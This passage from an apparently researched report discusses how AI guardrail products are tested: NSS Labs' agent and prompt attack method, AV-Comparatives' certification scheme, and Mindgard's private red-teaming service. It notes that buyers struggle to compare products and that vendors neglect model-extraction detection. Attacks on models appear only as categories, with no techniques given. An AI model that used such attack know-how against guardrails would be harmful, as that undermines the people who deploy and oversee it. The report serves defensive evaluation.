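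NSS Labs (2026) announced a test method that covers agents' tool calls as well as prompts and uses hundreds of thousands of attack variations. Vendors don't see all the test cases in advance, which makes the tests harder to prepare for. But NSS Labs tests each product only on the features its vendor documents. This is fair to specialised products, but it lets a vendor avoid a bad result on a difficult attack by not claiming to detect it. Model extraction isn't one of the method's eight areas. F5, AWS and Microsoft, which all sell guardrails, supported an NSS Labs white paper on testing them, according to IT Brief UK's *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (2026). That may explain why F5's advice to buyers is so similar to NSS Labs'.

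Testers of AI security products could use a simpler format, the pass-or-fail certification used for other security products. AV-Comparatives' *Process Injection Certification Test 2026* (2026) covers attacks that hide hostile code inside a running program. To pass, products had to prevent or detect at least two-thirds of the scenarios without a false alarm, and few did. The laboratory names only the products that passed, so a buyer can't tell a failed product from one that never took part.

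A company can also pay for a private test. Mindgard (2026) launched a service that attacks a customer's guardrails under realistic conditions, including in agents. This could show the customer whether its guardrails work, but other buyers won't see the results unless the customer publishes them.

Current testing practice supports the commercial explanation best for model extraction, because a vendor would get no credit for a good detector under either laboratory's scheme. But buyers also struggle to compare products on typed attacks, which vendors cover anyway. Poor measurement can therefore explain how weak products stay on the market, but it can't by itself explain why vendors neglect some attacks more than others.
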